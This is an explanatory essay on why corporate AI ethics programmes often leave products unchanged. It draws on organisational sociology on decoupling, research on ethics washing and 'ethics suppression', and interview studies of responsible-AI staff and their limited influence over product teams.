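# Superficial corporate responsibility for AI ethics: publicity, social responsibility projects and crisis response in place of changes to products

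## What an AI company's ethics work consists of, and what counts as superficial

Most large companies that build artificial intelligence have published ethical principles, and many employ people to put them into practice. These employees measure the harms a system causes, advise engineers on reducing them, audit models and do "red teaming", which means deliberately attacking a system to see how it fails. In *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 such employees at eight technology companies and found the same kind of work under the names responsible AI, AI ethics, and trust and safety.

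*How Can We Know if You are Serious?* (Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade, 2025) defines an ethics office as a part of an organisation that deals with the other parts, including research and development, so that the company develops and uses AI in accordance with ethical values. Companies give these offices different names, such as Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, Salesforce's Office of Ethical and Humane Use, and Twitter's Trust and Safety Council, which Twitter dissolved in 2022. An office can meet this definition without succeeding. When a company advertises an office as promoting ethical values but the office does not affect what other units do, Biddle and colleagues call it symbolic, though they add that its staff may be well-intentioned and their advice thoughtful.

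Corporate responsibility for AI is superficial to the extent that it does not change product decisions, which are choices about what a company builds, trains, releases, delays, restricts or withdraws. At the executive level, ethics work can be reduced to publicity, social projects separate from the products, and quick fixes after a scandal, while most product decisions stay the same.

### From principles to frameworks

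Companies began the current wave of AI ethics work by writing principles and internal rules. According to Google's *Responsible AI*, Google was among the first companies to publish AI principles, in 2018, and has issued a yearly report since 2019. Microsoft wrote the first version of its Responsible AI Standard, a set of internal rules for product teams, in 2019. Principles from different institutions and countries are much alike, and most include fairness, safety, accountability, privacy and transparency.

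By 2025 the prominent document was the safety framework, in which a developer publishes which risks it tests for and what it will do if a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It is narrower than the older principles because it concerns "severe harm", which the company defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI deals with lesser harms elsewhere, so a developer could keep every promise in such a framework and still sell a biased hiring tool. In May 2026 OpenAI added a Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026), which ties parts of the earlier, voluntary framework to obligations under a California law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

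Job titles have also changed. According to the Forrester analyst Brandon Purcell in Computer Weekly's *The rise (or not) of AI ethics officers*, companies outside the technology industry tend to avoid the word "ethics" because it suggests one particular morality and multinationals work across many. They hire for "responsible AI", and most of them want "AI governance". The new titles don't show how much authority a role has. Isabella Grandi of the consultancy NTT Data says that in most places ethical oversight is an extra duty for someone in data governance or the legal department, with limited influence.

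### One product from proposal to release

Copilot Health is a section of Microsoft's Copilot chatbot where users can ask health questions and share medical records and readings from wearable devices. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes its development from the first idea to launch. Because the account is Microsoft's own, it is decent evidence of the stages at which the company made decisions but weak evidence of how well it made them.

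A company first has to decide whether to build a product, and ethics work can enter here as a list of projects that it refuses or accepts only on conditions. Microsoft distinguishes restricted, sensitive and unsupported uses in its entry for the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a scheme under which AI developers describe how they manage risk. A use is sensitive if it could foreseeably affect a person's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or undermine human rights. Microsoft's users were already asking its consumer products more than 50 million health questions a day, and the company responded with a dedicated service, Copilot Health, which went through a sensitive-use review.

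Executives and the heads of product groups choose the projects. Ethics staff often get involved too late to have a say. One told Ahlawat and colleagues that, with few exceptions, product teams seemed to leave responsible AI until development was almost finished.

The next part of the work is choosing training data, for which Microsoft's image generators, MAI-Image-1 and MAI-Image-2, are a better example. Their developers filtered out explicit violence and child sexual abuse imagery, reasoning that a model is less likely to produce realistic versions of such images if it wasn't trained on them. The engineers who train a model control this step, and mistakes are hard to undo. The interviewee who described late consultation therefore concentrated on fixes that a team could still apply at the end, instead of pressing for new data.

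The Copilot Health team tested the product with large-scale automated checks that clinicians had helped design. At the same time, more than 250 licensed clinicians from over two dozen countries, along with members of the public, judged it for clarity, tone, helpfulness and safety. Ethics staff generally have the most freedom during testing. Ahlawat and colleagues found that they have far more control over identifying and measuring problems than over mitigation, which is a change to a system or its release that is supposed to reduce a harm. Unlike measurement, mitigation may disrupt other people's schedules.

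Some mitigations also improve the product. Microsoft's team designed Copilot Health to ask follow-up questions because it worried that a user might mention calf pain but leave out a recent long-haul flight, which would change what answer is safe. Others have drawbacks. When testers found that MAI-Image-1 might depict children whom the user had not explicitly asked for, the team made its filter more sensitive and accepted that it would also block some harmless images.

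Trade-offs of this sort usually fall to the product manager, who sets a product's priorities and prepares it for launch. In earlier research, engineers and professional ethicists described product managers as gatekeepers. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, interviewed 25 product managers and surveyed 303 people in product roles, and concluded that product managers instead see themselves as "guardrails" who uphold standards set by senior leaders.

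The next step is the release review, which a product must pass before launch. Ahlawat and colleagues found that companies with well-established release reviews ran them alongside privacy, security and accessibility reviews. At these companies, legal and policy staff flagged high-risk products, and named individuals approved each stage. Teams had to make essential changes before release, but changes that took longer could wait for a later version.

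For the most advanced models, more senior people make the decision. At OpenAI, an internal group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the result. According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), a launch forum inside its research laboratory, Google DeepMind, approves models, and applications go through central risk reviews and their own forums. Microsoft's Responsible AI Council, which meets quarterly under the company's president and its chief technology officer, supervises the whole programme. Its members are vice presidents from engineering, sales and other business functions, so they oversee rules that constrain the businesses they run.

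Microsoft reports nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026, and more than 450 sensitive-use reviews. Its chapter on release does not give the number of products the company refused or delayed. The totals show that Microsoft conducts reviews on a large scale, but not how often a review changes the outcome.

Companies continue to make decisions about a product after its launch. Microsoft opened Copilot Health to selected adult users in the United States in May 2026 to gather feedback before offering it more widely. Across all its products, the company's security response centre received over 11,000 AI-related reports in 2025 and opened full safety or security cases for more than 600 of them. Security, product and legal staff share responsibility for responding.

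### Three activities that can stand in for product changes

Here, an activity counts as a substitute if a company could carry it out in full without changing any product decision. It still counts if it accompanies real changes, as it often does.

Publicity is the easiest form of superficial ethics work. A company can publish principles, give speeches and appoint well-known advisers without changing any of its models. In 2019, for example, Google appointed an outside council whose advice its engineers were free to ignore.

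Corporate social responsibility (CSR) is voluntary company activity for social benefit. In AI, it mostly consists of grants and "AI for good" projects run alongside the core products. One example is Google's flood forecasting, which Google says covers 700 million people. Its value is hard to dispute, but Google could run it whether its rules for the Gemini chatbot were strict, lax or nonexistent. Google describes AI responsibility as having two aspects: reducing risks, and improving lives and addressing social and scientific challenges. A flood forecast and a delayed launch both count as responsibility under that definition, so readers have to distinguish them. Google reports on both, and its 2026 report gives far more space to testing and launch reviews than to floods.

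Emergency intervention, a fast change to a product after harm or criticism has become public, fits the definition less neatly because it does alter a product. Several of the ethics workers whom Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed had been called in to fix problems that the media had criticised. They built their tools in a hurry for one system and could not simply reuse them in another. Such a repair can leave unchanged the choice of project, the data, the tests and the review that let the fault through, in which case the next product is developed in the same way.

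A company can also respond to a problem by changing its product. Outside researchers found that attackers could use Copilot to open files without leaving the usual trace in an audit log. Microsoft corrected the log and has since used the data platform from that investigation to speed up its searches for other threats.

### Ethics washing

Critics usually accuse companies that rely on these substitutes of "ethics washing", a term modelled on greenwashing. In April 2024, Biddle and colleagues searched Web of Science, a database of academic literature, and found only 20 English-language documents that used the term in their titles, abstracts or keywords. Fifteen of them defined it. The definitions differed, but all involved signalling about ethics and an intention or behaviour that does not sufficiently match the signal. The signal might be an advertising campaign or the publicised hiring of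 an ethics expert.

Definitions of ethics washing based on intention are common. Carnegie Council, an organisation that promotes ethics in international affairs, describes it as "feigning ethical consideration" to look better. Applying this definition requires knowing what executives were thinking. Biddle and colleagues do not object to talk of intentions, but they prefer to define ethics washing by behaviour, as signalling a commitment to ethics without acting in sufficient accord with it. They want consumers, journalists and voters to be able to assess companies from outside, and outsiders can observe only conduct. For the same reason, they offer a set of questions about how much power an ethics office has.

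The choice between the intention-based and behavioural definitions matters in hard cases. If executives sincerely promise to test every model for bias but release half of them untested under deadline pressure, the company is ethics washing by the behavioural definition but not by the intention-based one, because nobody feigned anything. If a cynical company adopts a strict review purely for good press but follows it every time, it is not ethics washing by the behavioural definition. That definition is the better one for anyone concerned with what happens to the products, but it does not settle whom to blame, a question Biddle and colleagues set aside.

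They judge a company's ethics work against the company's own claims, so the assessment does not depend on any particular ethical theory. If an ethics office advertises only that the company obeys the law, they check whether the company does. Most AI companies that advertise their ethics claim or imply more than that.

A company that behaves badly but makes no ethical claims is not ethics washing, because the term refers to a gap between what a company signals about its ethics and what it does. A company can therefore escape the charge by dropping its ethical claims, without improving a single product. A company that makes no such claims may well do more damage than a hypocritical one.

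The word "sufficient" makes the definition imprecise. Biddle and colleagues leave the threshold open, but suggest in a footnote weighing how far the conduct departs from the claim and how serious the consequences are. For example, exaggerating the rigour of bias tests is a serious matter if the system then contributes to a false arrest. In borderline cases, two observers could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether to use the term.

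"AI washing" means exaggerating the part that AI plays in a product or business, whereas ethics washing concerns how a company behaves with the technology. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission penalised two investment advisers for misleading statements about their use of AI. Since 2026 critics have also applied "AI washing" to employers who blame AI for lay-offs that have other causes.

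### Decoupling

Sociologists of organisations use an older term, decoupling, for the separation of an organisation's formal policies and structures from what it does day to day. Unlike ethics washing, decoupling doesn't require a public claim. If a company has an internal rule on bias testing that it has never mentioned in public, and no team follows the rule, the company has decoupled policy from practice without deceiving any customer. If it then advertises the rule, the same gap may count as ethics washing.

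Smith and colleagues argue that principles are much easier to use for ethics washing than internal audits, because principles are easy to write and audits are hard to carry out. Either can be genuine or fake, depending on whether the company turns its principles and policies into regular practice. A product manager they interviewed, given the pseudonym Jill, compared companies' mission statements with their conduct and saw "a void in between the two things".

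That void can arise without senior leaders planning it. It can come from a culture of prioritizing speed to market, or from lower-level employees having unclear duties, getting no reward for raising problems, and believing that another team is handling them.

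## Why executives can support ethics programmes that leave products unchanged

An executive can want an ethics programme, fund it and defend it in public even if it changes few of the company's products. The main explanation comes from the sociology of organisations. Meyer and Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that schools, hospitals and companies often adopt offices, policies and procedures that barely affect their work, because outsiders expect a proper organisation to have them. An organisation that meets this expectation looks legitimate and finds it easier to attract money and support, whether or not its work improves.

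Meyer and Rowan call such expectations "myths", meaning that people take them for granted without checking results, not that the expectations are false.

### From outside pressure to a separate structure

In an AI company, the process would begin when employees, journalists, customers or legislators ask what the company is doing about biased or dangerous systems. The company responds with something visible, such as published principles, a senior appointment or a review board. Conflict arises later, when the review board wants another month of testing for a product that already has a launch date and a rival. Executives could make the review binding and accept the delay, or they could decouple the board from the launch decision by keeping it as an adviser and leaving the date to the product team.

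Meyer and Rowan also explain that organisations decouple a structure that gets in the way, instead of dropping it, because decoupling avoids the problems that the alternatives create. An organisation that refuses to have the structure loses support. Admitting that the structure doesn't work removes the reason for having it, and promising to reform it concedes that the present version is inadequate.

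Organisations keep their formal structure separate from their actual work in several ways. Managers delegate to professionals and do not inspect what they do. They also keep goals vague and avoid collecting data on results. Meyer and Rowan give the example of hospitals, which treat patients but try to ignore cure rates. Microsoft similarly reports its total number of AI reviews without saying how many products were refused or delayed, though it may have good reasons for leaving that number out.

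An ethics programme that leaves products unchanged depends on what Meyer and Rowan call a logic of confidence and good faith, in which everyone assumes that everyone else is doing their job. A product manager assumes that the ethics team has checked the model, the ethics team assumes that the product manager will act on its report, and the executive above them assumes both. Even a well-meaning executive has a reason not to inspect their work closely, because doing so would signal distrust and might expose the gap between the programme and the products.

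Decoupling is more likely where outsiders can't easily judge the output. Meyer and Rowan contrast schools with car makers, whose customers and regulators can inspect every car. Like car makers, AI companies can measure some things precisely, such as revenue, users and release dates. But like schools, they also produce something that is hard to judge, because there is no agreed measure of whether a chatbot treats people fairly. An ethics policy can therefore become separated from the company's actual work more easily than a sales target can.

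Meyer and Rowan developed this theory from research on schools and did not test it on companies. Later researchers did.

### What companies did with policies they had announced

*Integrated and decoupled corporate social performance* (Weaver, Treviño and Cochran, 1999) studies formal ethics programmes in corporations, using survey answers and archival records. It distinguishes practices integrated into a company's ordinary work, such as basing part of a manager's bonus on ethical conduct, from practices the company can easily decouple from that work, such as sending all employees a code of conduct.

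The results generally supported the theory that outside pressure encourages easily decoupled ethics practices, while commitment among top managers can encourage both these and integrated ones. Codes and ethics offices are therefore weak evidence of commitment, because executives who are only responding to pressure also create them. An integrated practice is better evidence. However, the data are correlational, and managers who already run a thorough programme may describe themselves as more committed.

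The same researchers surveyed 254 of the largest American companies in the 1990s. According to the University of Delaware press release *How serious is big business about ethics*, 98% of the companies had an ethics code or policy. At 137 companies, a single officer was formally responsible for ethics, but more than half of those companies said the officer spent 10% or less of their time on it. Only 19 companies had an officer who spent more than 90%. In 46% of the companies, the chief executive sent employees just one company-wide message about ethics a year.

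Weaver, Treviño and Cochran concluded in *Corporate Ethics Practices in the Mid-1990s* that the vast majority of firms had chosen the "lower cost, possibly more symbolic side of ethics activity". The word "possibly" is justified because the survey measured firms' effort, not their conduct, and a part-time ethics officer might be enough in a company with few problems.

It is hard to measure how much of an ethics policy a company has carried out, because nobody knows what full implementation would be. Progress on a share buyback can be measured, because the board authorises the company to buy a stated number of its own shares. The purchases return cash to shareholders that managers could otherwise spend as they chose. The company announces the plan to the press but doesn't have to buy any shares by a given date.

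*Decoupling Policy from Practice* (Westphal and Zajac, 2001) followed 412 large and medium-sized US companies at a time when investors were demanding more control over managers. These companies adopted 544 plans to buy back their own shares between September 1986 and December 1990, compared with 148 in the previous five years. In each year a plan was in force, they bought on average about 9% of the shares it allowed them to buy.

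Companies bought back less stock when the chief executive had more power over the board. Westphal and Zajac measured this power by combining how long the chief executive had served compared with the directors, how many directors had joined after the chief executive, whether the chief executive also chaired the board, and how much stock the directors owned. They describe the political factors as strong predictors, but the effect of power by itself was small. In their main model, which controls for cash flow, debt, size and other factors, a one-standard-deviation increase in power was associated with a yearly purchase rate about 0.4 percentage points lower.

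Companies also carried out less of their buyback plans if they shared directors with firms that had left plans unused, or if they had previously adopted an executive pay plan and not used it. Pressure from large shareholders did not guarantee action. In some of the models, companies bought back less stock when pension funds, banks and other institutions held more of their shares. This fits the finding that outside pressure led companies to adopt the ethics programme structures that were easiest to decouple.

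The pay plans were long-term incentive plans, which companies adopted to tie executives' pay to shareholders' returns. In 54% of cases, the company never granted any shares under the plan. Westphal and Zajac (1994), in *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans*, found this was especially common in firms with powerful chief executives and poor past performance. Early adopters were more likely to be serious about the plans, while later adopters may have been seeking legitimacy.

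Westphal and Zajac (1998), in *Symbolic Management of Stockholders*, analysed over 400 corporations across ten years and concluded that symbolic action could please stockholders and deter more substantial reforms. If AI ethics works in the same way, an ethics office without power could make a binding review less likely, because critics would believe the company had already dealt with the problem. The comparison is limited because buybacks and pay plans directly affect executives' money and discretion, whereas an ethics review mostly threatens launch dates and revenue.

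### Policies that companies carry out without effect

A company can also do everything its policy requires without achieving the policy's purpose. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, call this means–ends decoupling and distinguish it from the more familiar gap between policy and practice.

Suppose every team runs the bias test that its company requires before launch, but the test uses tidy sample questions that look nothing like what users type. The company has kept its promise without protecting users any better. An internal auditor who checks only whether teams ran the test will find nothing wrong.

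Bromley and Powell link the change to growing demands for accountability and transparency, which push organisations to align their practices with their policies. These demands make it harder to ignore a policy openly, but they are less effective against a policy that doesn't work, particularly where cause and effect are hard to trace. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) similarly argues that research on corporate social responsibility needs to move from whether companies implement their activities to how those activities affect society and the environment.

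For executives, means–ends decoupling is easy to live with. They can truthfully report full compliance, and they may believe that the policy works.

### How symbolic structures can come to count as compliance

The sociologist Lauren Edelman argued that companies can influence what the law comes to require of them, so regulation may not be a remedy. Her main example was American employment law. Statutes prohibited discrimination but left it unclear what an employer had to do to comply. Employers responded with written policies, equal-opportunity officers and grievance procedures, which lawyers and personnel managers promoted as signs that an employer obeyed the law. Judges gradually began to accept these measures as evidence of fair treatment without looking closely at whether they worked.

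Westphal and Zajac describe an early case study by Edelman and colleagues of a small liberal arts college. The college's affirmative action officer issued policy statements that met the legal requirements while preserving discretion over whom the college hired and promoted.

The legal scholar Ari Waldman makes a similar argument about privacy. As Ahlawat and colleagues summarise his work, technology companies limit their privacy staff's contact with product teams and produce symbols of compliance such as extensive documentation. Compliance focuses on procedures, with few requirements about what a product must or must not do, so users are poorly protected.

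Ethics hotlines spread quickly once the law favoured them. *Is Formal Ethics Training Merely Cosmetic?* (Warren, Gaspar and Laufer, 2015) explains that US sentencing guidelines give companies incentives to set up formal ethics programmes. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the share of businesses with an anonymous hotline rose from about half in a 1999 survey to 95% in 2010, mostly after the guidelines and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law on corporate accounting. Yet in the 1990s survey of large companies, a quarter of the hotlines received no more than one call a month per 10,000 employees. This could mean that those companies had little wrongdoing to report or that their employees didn't trust the line, and a regulator who checks only that a hotline exists cannot tell which.

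AI companies are now in a comparable situation because some of their safety frameworks serve partly to meet legal obligations. Edelman's argument gives a reason to expect that regulators will accept empty frameworks if they only read them, and less reason if they also test the models or examine what happened when a model crossed a threshold. It is not evidence that regulators have already done so.

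### The assumptions that "ethics owners" work within

Shared beliefs can be an obstacle to ethics work, as can the losses an ethics rule would cause a company or its executives. Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd (2019) studied these beliefs by interviewing people at many Silicon Valley companies who were responsible for ethics practices across an organisation, whom they called "ethics owners". Some led responsible AI teams, while others headed policy, product or legal departments. Stanford HAI's *Inescapable Logics and Unresolvable Tensions* (2020) reports on a seminar in which Metcalf and Moss described three "logics", or common assumptions, that limit what ethics owners can achieve.

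One reason is meritocracy, the belief that wealth and power reflect ability. People who hold it may dismiss outside criticism, or treat ethics as a matter for each engineer's conscience, which takes the blame off the company.

Technological solutionism, the belief that every problem has a technical fix, makes executives receptive to a tool that measures bias and much less receptive to an argument against building the product. Moss pointed out that many of the most persistent social harms come from products that work as intended, so better engineering does not remove them.

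The third, market fundamentalism, relies on the market to sort good ideas from bad. Ethics owners adapt by choosing practices that do not affect profits and describing them in business terms. They also find it easier to argue for limiting a product's harms than for changes that would benefit users.

These beliefs can prevent a conflict from reaching an executive. If staff expect a proposal to withdraw a profitable product to sound unreasonable, they may propose a measurement tool instead, and the executive can approve every request without giving up revenue. Metcalf and Moss still thought that support from senior leaders increased an ethics owner's influence. Their evidence is what ethics owners reported about their own companies before the boom in generative AI, so it is better evidence of how the work felt to them than of how often products changed.

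### Competition and "ethics suppression"

That boom raised the cost of delay. Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft and argues that competition can drain authority from ethics structures that remain in place. Frimpong calls this "ethics suppression" and names five mechanisms:

- **Reduced escalation capacity:** ethics teams can advise but cannot challenge or change a decision.
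- **Temporal compression:** shorter development cycles leave less time for review, which turns into a procedure.
- **Strategic prioritisation:** executives put speed and technical progress ahead of ethical concerns.
- **Organisational fragmentation:** engineering, legal, policy, security and product staff share the responsibility, and nobody clearly answers for the result.
- **Institutional visibility without operational authority:** the company advertises its ethics work, but that work has little influence on decisions.

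The last item is close to Frimpong's definition of ethics suppression, so it describes the outcome more than explains it. The other four are plausible causes and can reinforce one another. For example, an objection that has to pass through five departments is more likely to fail when the launch is two weeks away.

Frimpong distinguishes suppression from ethics washing, which the paper defines by intention. Suppression concerns how much authority reviewers keep, so it can happen even where the commitments are sincere and the review process is real. If ethics washing is defined by behaviour instead, the two overlap when reviewers have lost authority but the company still advertises the review as rigorous. More usefully, Frimpong adds that reviewers' authority can change over time, so the same office might have real influence in a quiet year and very little during a race with competitors.

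The evidence for this is thin. Frimpong used only public documents and press reports, coded them alone and interviewed nobody, and acknowledges these limitations in the paper. Frimpong also selected companies that had both strong competitors and documented controversies. The comparison included no company that faced little competition, and none that faced strong competition but kept its reviewers' authority, so it cannot show that competition caused the loss of authority.

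The individual cases also have problems. At Google, the main evidence is the dismissal of the ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, but Gebru left in December 2020, almost two years before ChatGPT set off the current race. For cuts to Google's responsible innovation teams, Frimpong cites a 2019 Forbes article whose headline is about the closure of the company's outside ethics board. At Microsoft, Frimpong found less visible conflict and concluded that even mature systems are at risk. The Microsoft case does little to support the theory if both conflict and its absence fit it.

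Public documents can show that a company had a review process, changed a policy or lost senior staff. They seldom record a launch that a reviewer quietly delayed, and journalists are more likely to hear about a dispute than about a review that worked. Testing Frimpong's claim would require dated internal records of what reviewers recommended, what executives then did, and how close a rival was to releasing a similar product. Without them, ethics suppression remains a reasonable but unconfirmed hypothesis about these four companies.

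### Whether decoupling requires bad faith

Meyer and Rowan thought that a formal structure can leave an organisation's work unchanged without anyone having planned it that way. They wrote that the confidence such structures generate is "in no way fraudulent". Staff who believe in the structure may work harder to make things turn out well.

*Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) offers more direct evidence from 17 multinational corporations, based on 359 interviews with people inside and outside the firms. It found that companies under identical pressures decoupled policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. When parts of a firm responded without coordinating with each other, the decoupling could be intentional or could arise unintentionally. In an AI company, the policy team might write a commitment for regulators while the product team sets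 a launch date and the sales team promises a feature to a customer. These decisions may be incompatible even though nobody has lied.

The buyback research points more towards self-interest. A company can abandon a buyback for innocent reasons, such as a price war, a lawsuit or an unexpected research project. Westphal and Zajac argue that such random events would be unlikely to correlate with the chief executive's power over the board across hundreds of firms. This is a good argument against attributing the whole pattern to accident, but it does not establish deceit, because they measured purchases and not motives. A chief executive could announce a buyback sincerely and then find a better use for the money every year.

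Executives can therefore support these programmes in good faith, though this research does not rule out bad faith in particular cases. Replacing a cynical executive with a sincere one could leave the products unchanged if the company kept the same deadlines, incentives and reporting lines.

### The case for the executives

Besides overseeing ethics, executives answer to investors, employees and customers. Delaying a product can hurt users as well as profits, for example when it would have helped people find medical care. Reviewers can also be wrong. Meyer and Rowan observe that general rules often suit particular cases badly, just as a conventional treatment may make little sense for a given patient. Allowing practice to depart somewhat from the rules lets people who know the case use their judgement. On this view, an executive who takes an objection seriously and launches anyway has done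 the job properly.

This is a good defence of any single decision, but a much weaker defence of a structure in which objections could never have prevailed. The weakness shows only across many decisions. If reviewers win when a change is cheap and lose whenever it is expensive, it becomes hard to believe that executives are weighing the objections on their merits. Frimpong adds that the later costs of weak oversight, through litigation, withdrawn products and lost trust, may outweigh the time it saves, but gives no figures for either.

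A symbolic structure may also gain force over time. People hired for appearances can take the job seriously, and employees and journalists can quote a published promise back at executives. The closest precedent is privacy. Ahlawat and colleagues cite research in which privacy professionals, from front-line staff to chief privacy officers, introduced internal audits and dedicated engineering teams. Waldman concluded that the same profession's work ends up serving corporate surveillance. These accounts are compatible, because an audit can improve how a company handles personal data without changing its decision to collect so much of it. The incentive-plan research also gives less reason for optimism, since the symbolic plans deterred stronger reforms.

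## What ethics staff can and cannot change in a product

Ethics staff can usually find and measure a problem in a product, but other people decide whether to fix it. This is the central finding of Ahlawat and colleagues, who interviewed 26 people for 30 to 60 minutes each between February and July 2023. All of them worked in the United States and had worked on AI ethics within the previous three years, mostly as engineers or product and project managers. Five were contractors or volunteers. Half the participants came from five companies that mainly sell to other businesses, and half from three social media companies.

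The researchers wanted to know what happens to real products, so they excluded people who did only research and never dealt with a product team. They also excluded legal and policy staff. Their interviews are good evidence of what happens when an ethics employee asks for a change, but weaker evidence of why a product team or an executive refuses, because the researchers heard only the ethics employees' side. The participants were also partly self-selected. The researchers found them through LinkedIn, personal contacts, online groups and referrals, and people with a grievance may have been more willing to talk than people whose work was going smoothly.

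### Measuring a problem and fixing it

The people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed could describe at length how they found problems and built metrics, but many admitted they knew little about what product teams had finally decided. Some product teams may have made fixes that the ethics staff never heard about.

One applied scientist joined the work on a major launch three months before the release date and was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best." The company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures. In the same interviews, a participant described adding a fairness metric to the company's A/B testing platform, which compares versions of a product by giving them to different groups of users, but said that "getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another".

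Ethics staff win some changes. Before the release of a generative AI product, one ethics team wanted to restrict certain sensitive inputs and outputs because people might misuse them. The product team refused because it saw the feature as an exciting selling point. After some discussion, the product team chose to keep the feature but accept the ethics team's stricter recommendations for other parts of the system, which made the product more cautious.

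Ethics staff need cooperation from product teams even to measure how a product behaves. One product team did not give ethics staff access to a version of its system that matched what users would get, so the ethics staff had to write their own scripts to collect the product's output. Other participants tried to document models whose original developers had left, and found that nobody understood the whole system. Some product teams kept their release dates secret, which made it hard to plan a fix that would take months.

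Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, found similar obstacles in 25 interviews, most of them with current or former ethics workers. Product managers controlled the time and money for collecting a better dataset, relabelling an old one or running a fairness evaluation. Few were hostile. Sam (a pseudonym), a former employee of a large technology company, said that teams generally liked her suggestions but were under pressure to launch. Executives had set the launch dates partly to beat investors' expectations.

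Ali and colleagues also cite a survey of algorithm auditors, 80% of whom had made recommendations that the audited organisation did not carry out. This figure includes auditors who had only one recommendation ignored, so organisations may still have carried out most of the recommendations they received.

Some ethics staff think this division of labour is right. Several of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed thought their role was to provide information, and that they lacked the background to make the final trade-offs. One was frustrated that product teams compromised on ethics to move faster, but still thought product managers should decide, because a model also has to be useful and affordable to run. This is a reasonable argument against giving ethics staff the final say on everything, but it doesn't justify letting a team ignore a serious finding without giving a reason.

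### The two arguments that move product teams

Ethics staff who can't order a change have to persuade someone to make it. According to Ahlawat and colleagues, the argument that works best is that the law requires the change. One participant said that if a single lawyer calls something a legal requirement, "this will override any amount of executive disgruntlement and disagreement".

Legal arguments are effective because most other warnings about AI are speculative. A product manager can picture next quarter's revenue more easily than an unprecedented harm that might affect some users. When a law applies, the company risks a regulator's objection, a fine and bad publicity. Some companies had entire teams working on model documentation or fairness in ad delivery because legislation covered those subjects.

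Fear of bad press also motivates companies outside the technology industry. For *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024) interviewed 16 people at 13 companies, including banks, a manufacturer and a healthcare firm, between July and September 2023. They asked what had led companies to put more resources into responsible AI. Nearly all participants mentioned legal compliance, and all mentioned the fear of bad press. Companies even feared lawsuits they would probably win, because a court case can force them to hand over embarrassing internal documents.

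The law can also obstruct ethics work. To check whether a system treats women and men equally, a company needs to know its users' gender, and some rules restrict collecting or using that information. One participant's company got around this by recording pronouns instead. Other participants said it was unclear what a regulation required, or worried that studying a problem might itself create legal risk. A strong legal argument therefore helps most when the rule is specific and staff can lawfully get the data they need to follow it.

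The other effective argument is that the change will improve the product. A chatbot that makes things up or insults people is less attractive to customers, so an ethics team and a product team can both want it fixed. An ethics worker whom Ali and colleagues call Kate rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with engineers, and told them she was there to help them make a better product.

Some ethics staff presented ethics as a matter of product quality as a tactic, while others sincerely believed the two were much the same. At social media companies, ethics staff looked for solutions that kept people on the platform or increased the time they spent there. This approach can work well when the people being harmed are also valuable customers, but it helps less when the harmful feature is popular.

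Ethics staff also need numbers to argue for changes on the grounds of product quality. Companies judge teams by measures such as revenue and monthly users, and ethics staff often have nothing comparable. James, a doctoral student who had interned at a large company, had to look for evidence that harm connected to its platform would cost more than slowing the platform down. He never saw evidence strong enough to convince anyone. When ethics staff recommended fairness tools, engineers asked whether a score of 80% or 85% would be enough, and there was often no legal or technical standard for deciding.

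### Minimum viable ethics

In software development, a "minimum viable product" is the simplest version of a product that a company can usefully release. Ahlawat and colleagues call the result of relying on these arguments "minimum viable ethics", a narrow practice that mainly deals with legal risks and product quality. A crisis can temporarily widen this practice, but otherwise ethics staff have little chance of getting the company to act on other problems.

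The limits on what ethics staff can change are clearest when a fairness problem poses no immediate or near-term legal risk and fixing it would strongly conflict with product goals. A product manager who worked on fairness said that in such cases "there's just virtually no way to get that work on the road today".

Work on problems that affect few people is hard to justify, because ethics teams often show their value by citing the number of users they have helped. One engineer wanted to promote better local content about civic life. The product team resisted because this "little sliver of content" would not improve its main performance figures.

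Legal work can also displace other work. One participant had worked on explaining AI decisions to users until the team moved to compliance. The participant felt the team was now serving the company and its regulators instead of users. Other staff said their companies had neglected work on giving users more control.

The safest choice for a company sometimes creates a different harm. If a system produces offensive text about a minority, blocking every mention of that minority reduces the risk of a scandal but also removes the group from the system's output. A quality metric may not detect this, particularly if most users never search for the blocked words.

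Neither argument helps much in deciding whether to build a product at all. Several people told Ali and colleagues about an ethics problem best solved by leaving AI out of the feature. A team whose job is to make AI products legal and reliable is poorly placed to recommend that.

Minimum viable ethics could still prevent a great deal of harm. Discrimination is often illegal, and false answers are bad for business, so a company that dealt thoroughly with both would have much safer products. The interviews can't establish how much harm remains outside these categories, but they show that staff hold back some proposals because they expect a refusal.

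Interviewees also disagreed about how much a company should fix before release. People inside the companies already knew about some of the problems that made news after generative AI products launched. One participant nevertheless supported their company's decision to market a new system as highly experimental, arguing that everyone knew it would make mistakes. That argument is more convincing for a chatbot that writes poems than for one that gives medical advice.

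### What gave ethics staff more influence

Required release reviews gave ethics staff more power in negotiations. According to Ahlawat and colleagues, the reviews were optional at first in some companies, and ethics staff had to go from team to team asking people to take part. Once the staff had improved the process and product teams had got used to it, senior leaders made it compulsory. Teams then expected a review and had to think about possible harms in advance. Some senior leaders read the review documents closely enough to ask whether a team had picked only its most flattering data.

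A few of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed worked at companies that required an impact assessment at the start of development and sent sensitive projects to a committee for approval. Most had nothing comparable. Those who did mostly approved of the system, though interviewees had mixed feelings about checklists. A checklist might not change a product by itself, but it could bring a project to the attention of an expert who would ask harder questions.

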